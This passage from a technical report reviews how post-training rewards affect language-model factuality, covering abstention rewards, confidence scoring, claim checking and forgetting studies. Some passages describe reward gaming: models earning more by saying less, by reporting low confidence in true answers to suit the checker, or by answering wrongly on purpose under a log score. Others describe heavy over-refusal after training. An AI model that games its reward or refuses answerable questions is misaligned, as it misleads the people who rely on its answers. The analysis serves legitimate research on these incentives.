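$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. Answering at confidence $c$ earns $2c - 1$ on average, so abstaining is better when $c$ is below 0.5.

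Take the eight attempts at the chemist's birth date again, with two right, three wrong and three "I don't know". Under the correct-answer reward, GRPO gave wrong answers and abstentions the same advantage, −0.58. With three levels, the mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation 0.78, which gives

$$\text{right: } +1.44, \qquad \text{abstained: } +0.16, \qquad \text{wrong: } -1.12$$

Training now slightly favours abstaining, because wrong attempts outnumber right ones. With four right, one wrong and three abstentions, abstaining would have an advantage of −0.54, so training would discourage it. The model also learns from questions it never gets right. If four attempts are wrong and four are abstentions, the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1, whereas the model would learn nothing from the correct-answer reward.

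Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had Llama 3.3 70B compare each answer with a reference answer. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's results without documents, averaged over CRAG and three question sets it had not trained on. The last column is the remainder.

| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
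| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward stopped the models from abstaining. The three-level reward prevented about 30 false answers for each correct answer lost. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio was about 12 to one, still better than the five to one that Gekhman and colleagues got by relabelling training questions. When the models could read retrieved web pages, Llama's correct answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and its false answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

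Larger models benefit less. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of false answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and the share of correct answers stayed at about 51%.

The score for abstaining sets how cautious the model becomes. Wei and colleagues varied it on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
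| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and false ones by only 3.6 points. That trade-off may still suit a medical service, but the developer has to choose the reward before training. The reward also does not train the model to distinguish an answer with 51% confidence from one with 99% confidence.

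### Scoring stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with every answer. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier score from the correct-answer reward:

$$r = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

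The average reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, $q$, equals its true confidence, $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, reporting 1 gives 0.20, and reporting 0 gives 0. When the model reports its true confidence, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The three-level reward is a special case of this one. A stated confidence of 1 earns +1 or −1, and a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, just as abstaining does. But the two rewards teach different behaviour when the model is unsure:

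| True chance of being right | Truthful confidence, average reward | Three-level reward for answering | Best choice with three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 | Answer |

With RLCR, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right receives some reward on average, so the model learns to give its best guess and label it as doubtful. A developer can then hide answers below a chosen confidence level and change that level without retraining the model.

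Some other ways of scoring confidence would encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 0.6 confidence, would earn $0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, which is more. The Brier score removes this incentive because its penalty can't exceed 1, the reward for a right answer.

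Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
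| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training task and barely changed accuracy. On the other tests, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, calibration error was less than half that of the model trained with the ordinary reward, but still large. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

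The confidence scores were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model trained with RLCR gave a randomly chosen right HotpotQA answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who hid the low-confidence answers would therefore still show many false answers and hide many true ones.

For a version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues added a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples before reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). On other subjects, this improved calibration but cut accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that catastrophic forgetting caused the drop.

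### Checking the claims in a long answer

Long answers such as biographies need a reward based on their individual claims. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) used DPO to make models more factual, as FLAME later did in its preference stage. More recent methods check claims during reinforcement learning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with this reward for long answers:

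$$r = f_{\text{claims}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

A language model splits the answer into claims and checks them against documents. The term $f_{\text{claims}}$ is 1 if the documents support every claim and 0 otherwise, while $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. $p_{\text{density}}$ is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for an answer with some extra information and 1 for a bare answer. Some questions came with a reference text, but for others, adapted from TriviaQA, only the checking model saw the documents.

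A model can score higher on this reward by saying less. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true. A four-claim answer is then entirely true 81% of the time, and a fifteen-claim answer 46% of the time. Even with the full 0.2 penalty for thin content, the short answer averages 0.61, compared with 0.46 for a long answer with no penalty. If each claim had a 99% chance of being true, the long answer would average 0.86 and the short one 0.76. So the penalty favours detailed answers only when the model is already very accurate.

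The models' answers became shorter. The table gives the average number of claims per answer on 100 questions each from FActScore and LongFact, another test of long answers. These averages are calculated from the published precision and claim counts.

| Model and test | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
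| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |

On LongFact, Qwen made six fewer true claims and about two fewer false ones, which many readers would consider a change for the worse. On FActScore, where most of its claims had been false, the change was clearly an improvement. But the rise in true claims may not be robust, since a version trained without any check on the reasoning made only 2.7 true claims per answer. Qwen also refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and the headline accuracy, which rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, counts refusals as correct.

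Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to preserve detail. The first gave the model a bonus when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge rated short, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original had. Answers grew longer, but they were less accurate than those from the other two approaches on every long-answer test. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims made little difference.

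Rewarding detail can encourage a model to pad its answers with true but irrelevant claims, which is a reason to score relevance too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combined precision, detail and relevance in one reward.

### Rewarding individual reasoning steps

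When Wang, Yang and colleagues had the checker verify every claim in the reasoning as well, the models improved at answering from a supplied text but got worse on LongFact. The researchers suspect the checker counted ideas as false claims when the models were only trying them out.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, scored each sentence separately instead of giving the whole text one score. Leaving out a penalty for repeated phrases, each reasoning sentence receives

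$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the final answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is right but the text does not support the sentence} \\ 1 - 0.2\,L & \text{if the answer is right and the text supports the sentence} \end{cases}$$

Without the term $L$, the model could collect rewards for true sentences that add nothing. A sentence that closely resembles an earlier one counts as a repeat, and $L$ is the number of times the model has repeated that earlier sentence. The first repeat therefore earns 0.8, and the fifth earns nothing.

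FaithRL also cuts an attempt off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. Both versions share the same opening, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows. This resampling mattered most in tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, removing the resampling lowered the share of answers that the text supported from 79.8% to 67.2%, while removing the repeat penalty lowered it only to 77.9%.

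On five reading tests, that model's average answer score, based on word overlap with the reference, rose from 44.9 to 62.3, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 38.7. On one of the tests, NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. These models were given the relevant text, so the results show that their output became more faithful to it. The results are weak evidence about facts recalled from memory, where the checker would need another source for every step.

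To test whether false steps matter when the answer is right, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those steps. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions. This agrees with Atmakuru and Goyal's concern about false steps. But the figure overstates the risk, because the researchers kept the one question in every five that caused the most errors.

### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

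Reasoning sometimes leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. On TriviaQA, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers but changed 7.5% from right to wrong. In one case, the smaller Qwen3-4B correctly named Australia as the country that administers Christmas Island when it answered directly, but named the United Kingdom after reasoning.

Their method, MARGO, puts six attempts with reasoning and two direct answers into the same GRPO group. Right answers earn 1 and all others −1, apart from a small bonus for correct format. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a reasoned attempt with reward $R$ is

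$$(R - \mu_{\text{reason}}) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_{\text{reason}} - \mu_{\text{direct}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attempts with reasoning, here 0.75, and each $\mu$ is the average reward for one kind of attempt. Suppose three of the six reasoned attempts are right and both direct answers are. Then $\mu_{\text{reason}}$ is 0 and $\mu_{\text{direct}}$ is 1. A right reasoned attempt gets 0.75 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −1.25 instead of −1. If reasoning had done better than answering directly, the adjustment would have gone the other way.

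MARGO raised average accuracy across six factual tests from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions added less than one percentage point. The gain depended on choosing training questions for which reasoning clearly helped or clearly hurt. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B's average stayed at about 22.8%. MARGO's reward still counts abstention as an error, so it does not discourage guessing.

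### Correct, false and declined answers

The next table compares results before and after training. The models and tests differ between rows, so only the changes within each row are informative. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a separate reward for short questions, with 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for an unreadable one. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model is more than 10% confident in its answer.

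| Reward | Model and test | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Llama 3.1 8B, four tests without documents | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% |
| 0.1 for refusing, plus claim checking | Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% | 0.4% → 25.7% |
| 0.1 for refusing, plus claim checking | Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% | 26.7% → 85.2% |
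| Stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B, six tests outside training | 53.3% → 56.2% | 46.7% → 43.8%, including any declined | Not reported |
| Reasoning compared with direct answers | Qwen3-4B, six tests | 22.8% → 25.5% | 77.2% → 74.5%, including any declined | Not reported |

The large reductions in false answers all come from rewards that are higher for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, nearly all of the change was from false answers to refusals. The gain in correct answers on TriviaQA is harder to interpret, because the training data included TriviaQA's training questions.

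Some of this caution carries over to other subjects. After training on CRAG with the three-level reward, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.0% before. It declined to answer only 2.7% of them, whereas the model trained by SFT to say "I don't know" declined 91.3%.

But whether a model admits uncertainty may also depend on the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of a model's training prompts, then left it out of all the test prompts. The model refused none of the unanswerable questions. Wei and colleagues' prompts also included an instruction to admit uncertainty, so their model might abstain much less often in a chat without it.

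### When the checker is wrong

Errors by the checker change what the model learns. Suppose a checker recognises only a share $s$ of right answers because it rejects unfamiliar wording. With the three-level reward, answering at confidence $c$ then earns $2cs - 1$ on average. To maximise its reward, the model should answer only above 83% confidence if $s$ is 0.6, and never if $s$ is below 0.5. If the checker instead accepted all right answers and one wrong answer in five, the break-even confidence would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

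Wei and colleagues saw the first kind of failure when they replaced the language-model checker with a simple rule-based one. The model declined to answer about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. With the language-model checker, the share of false answers was similar under three different judges, ranging from 18.2% to 20.2%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same judge and instructions for training and testing, so some of their smaller gains could be specific to that judge.

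A confidence reward has a related weakness, because it trains the model to predict whether the checker will accept its answer, and the checker can reject a true one. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer on HotpotQA, so a model could get a higher reward by reporting low confidence in a true answer with unusual wording.

For long answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues instructed the checker to treat a claim as unsupported unless it found a passage in the documents that clearly supported it. The reward therefore penalises a true claim that the documents omit as much as a false one, which further encourages the model to say less. In early trials, this strict checker still gave better results than Gemini Flash.

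Meta researchers co-wrote *TruthRL*, and Xiaomi researchers co-wrote the study of short and long answers. Neither paper reports that the company has used the reward in a released model.

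## What comparisons of models before and after post-training show

Most of the experiments so far change one thing in training and measure the effect, often on facts about invented people. A finished chatbot combines the effects of several training stages, some of which make it better at answering factual questions. To measure how much factual accuracy a model loses overall, researchers compare it with an earlier version of itself. These comparisons suggest that ordinary post-training does much less damage than continual fine-tuning does in many experiments, and that most models gain at least as many right answers as they lose. But they seldom show which part of the training caused the changes.

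### Counting lost and gained answers separately

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after post-training. These may be the same 60 questions, or the model may have lost 15 right answers and gained 15 others. In the second case, its accuracy is unchanged, but it now fails on a quarter of the questions it used to get right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. With $N$ questions, the shares of answers lost and gained are

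$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{N}, \qquad G = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

The change in accuracy is $G - F$, which is zero in the example although both shares are 15%.

Most of their questions were multiple choice, so some lost answers were only lucky guesses that didn't come off a second time. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. With four options, there should be one lucky guess for every three wrong ones. If $a$ is accuracy, the share of answers that are right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$, and the share lost by chance is

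$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction for losses is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. The paper's formula therefore reduces a raw loss of 10% to 8%, although the paper gives about 6% for this example. The correction for gains is the same size, so subtracting both normally leaves the net change the same.

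The correction accounts for blind guesses but not for questions the model knows something about yet answers inconsistently. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each four-option question right and answers a set of them twice with no training in between, it will appear to forget 25% of them and learn another 25%. The correction removes only 8 points from each figure. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so part of what they count as forgetting is probably this kind of inconsistency.

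### Losses at each stage

They compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. The table gives some results from the October 2025 version of the paper, as corrected shares of all questions.

| Training | Model after training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
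| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset, from an instruction-tuned model | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset, from an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
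| Reasoning, large code dataset, from an instruction-tuned model | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset, from an instruction-tuned model | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting on Harmon and colleagues' scale, which counts a loss below 10% as low and one between 10% and 20% as moderate. Llama 3.1's overall accuracy rose by less than a point, even though more than a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

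Larger models forgot less. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite trend, but they fine-tuned their models on one task after another. Harmon and colleagues consider the forgetting in most earlier studies of this kind high, and they find far less in widely used models.

The breadth of the training data may explain the difference. The OpenThinker models, trained on several subjects, lost much less than the models trained only on mathematics or code. This would fit the replay experiments, where breadth also helped.

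The losses were also very uneven across subjects, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show.

| Category | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |

Most of the instruction-tuned models show the peaks in culture and knowledge, but these categories are less factual than liberal arts and science. Culture consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and knowledge includes counting objects and understanding short stories. Liberal arts includes questions on history, geography and law, and science includes questions on medicine, biology and physics. In these more factual categories, Llama lost fewer answers than it gained.

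However, those two categories may understate the loss. Most of their questions come from MMLU, where the post-trained models could reason before answering but the base models could not. Reasoning helps models recall facts, so a fact that had become harder to recall could still count as retained.

Other losses have little to do with facts. Some models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of a letter, or put the answer inside a program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which lost 21.4% of the answers, sometimes produced random text in several languages. The code-trained Qwen models seemed to forget a great deal when they received questions in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples.

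Harmon and colleagues also tested a remedy that takes little compute, averaging a model's weights from before and after training. This slightly improved one model, OpenThinker 7B, but made two others worse. A mix of OpenThinker3 7B and its starting model often repeated words without ever giving an answer. The researchers suspect that the two versions' weights differed too much for averaging to work.

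### Reasoning models without answer options

Multiple-choice tests show the model the right answer among the options, so they can miss failures of recall. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead used closed-book questions, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, to compare 12 reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length. Four had been trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, three with reinforcement learning alone, and five with SFT alone on reasoning written by a stronger model.

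| Training | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
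| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

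All four models with both stages did better on both tests. Of the eight with only one stage, four did worse on both tests, and all eight had a lower average across the two.

Yao and colleagues describe these falls as increased hallucination, but they measured only accuracy, which counts a refusal or an unfinished answer the same as a false one. Some of the models often failed to finish. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit. Such loops appeared in 14.7% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA, and in another 4.3% the final answer contradicted the reasoning. The model it was trained from had neither problem. Even if DeepMath-Zero would otherwise have answered all of these questions correctly, the two problems would explain only about 12 points of its 20-point fall.

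Calibration followed the same pattern. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B.

The paper also claims that models with only one stage partly lose the internal information about whether they are likely to be right. Its evidence comes from probes that predict from a model's internal states whether it will answer correctly. But the probe accuracies don't support the claim, because nine of the ten are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores in the table above. The probes may have always predicted a right answer, which would produce exactly those scores, or someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the paper.

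The paper's argument that the size of the weight changes can't explain the losses is more convincing. Relative to the comparison model, the average weight change was nearly 300 times as large in GLM-4-Z1-32B as in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B improved and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

### Why the pairs do not isolate a cause

The four successful pairs don't establish that SFT and reinforcement learning are safe together even if each is harmful alone, because three of them don't compare a model with its starting point. Qwen3-32B has the same weights with reasoning on and off, so that pair shows the effect of reasoning when answering. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B had already been through post-training. Only GLM-4-32B-Base is a base model, and its gain on SimpleQA is about 26 questions, which could be chance.

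Yu and colleagues point out that the training data, reward and optimization method also vary between these pairs. DeepSeek built R1 as a flagship product, while DeepMath-Zero came from a project on mathematics data, and either model might have turned out differently if trained on the other's questions. Testing whether the order of stages matters would require training copies of one base model in each of the three ways on comparable data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only released models and did no training themselves.

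Different setups may explain why reinforcement learning alone did poorly here but caused less forgetting than SFT in *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. That paper compared the two methods on the same tasks, starting from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The three models here started as base models and had to learn how to present an answer as well as how to reason.

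Yu and colleagues looked for stronger evidence that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. They define a test for any change in training or use. If $\Delta R$ is the resulting change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, the trade-off exists when

$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that matter, fixed in advance. Suppose both are 2 points. A method that raises mathematics scores by 10 points and lowers factual accuracy by 5 then meets the definition. But if the margin of error on the 5 points is 4, the true loss could be as small as 1 point, and the test is not passed. The two versions must also be alike in everything except the change under study.

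None of the 58 sources they reviewed passed the test, even when they relaxed the rules on thresholds and margins of error. They conclude that the question is open, since few researchers have run a suitable experiment. The test is also narrower than the subject of this report. Gekhman and colleagues showed that learning new facts can damage old ones, but their training was not meant to improve reasoning.

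Results can also depend on the type of answer. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on short questions, but Yu and colleagues cite a study of long answers in which R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than the models they were compared with. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes this as still debated for models with a complete post-training pipeline.

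### What OpenAI reported about its own models

Developers of commercial models can compare a model before and after post-training because they have the base model. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, post-training raised the model's calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074. The probabilities the base model gave to the four options had closely matched how often it was right, and after post-training they matched much less well. Accuracy hardly changed on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's abilities, although the averages could be this close even if the model had gained and lost many correct answers.

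OpenAI's later figures for its reasoning models attracted more attention. They come from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about people. The first two columns below are from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025. If both are shares of all questions, the other two columns can be calculated from them.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Accuracy on attempted questions |
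|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

For every 100 questions, the newer o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more false ones. This doubled the number of false answers, and the result became a standard example of reasoning models getting worse. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, which fits the table, since o3 left far fewer questions without a right or wrong answer. A reward that favours guessing could produce this change, but so could many other differences between the models. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result partly to its size, because smaller models store less knowledge about the world.

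The table shows that o3 answered more often than o1 and was less reliable when it did. But none of the three models is the base version of another, so the table doesn't show what o1 or o3 could do before post-training.

### Newer tests of finished models

More recent tests have the same limitation, though some separate false answers from abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test uses the same scoring as the three-level reward in *TruthRL*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, answered about 53% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of the rest, which is roughly 53 right, 41 wrong and 6 declined out of every 100 questions.

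*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on things that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more overall than models without reasoning. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but failed much more often on the other kinds of prompt. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. However, it often ran past the length limit at the medium and high settings.

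*HalluWorld* (2026) also varied how much a model reasons. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions with reasoning off, 5.0% at the low and medium settings, and 4.8% at the high setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 7.7–8.1% with it. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting. The questions seem to concern small simulated worlds, so these low rates are weak evidence of how often either model misremembers facts.

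Comparing a finished model under different reasoning settings is cleaner than comparing two products, but it can't show what training did. Scores from different tests also can't be combined to show change over time. Yu and colleagues note that PersonQA follows OpenAI's own procedure and that Vectara, which publishes a well-known hallucination ranking, has changed both its documents and its evaluation method.

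The main obstacle to these comparisons is that released models seldom come with a base model. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a high rate of false answers comes from gaps left by pretraining, from post-training or from unusually hard questions. Even open models often lack one. Yao and colleagues could include only one of the smaller Qwen3 models because the others had no released version from before the reasoning training. Olmo 3 is an exception, so anyone with enough computing power could count the PopQA questions that the larger Olmo 3 Think model stopped answering correctly, started answering correctly or began declining to answer during reinforcement learning.
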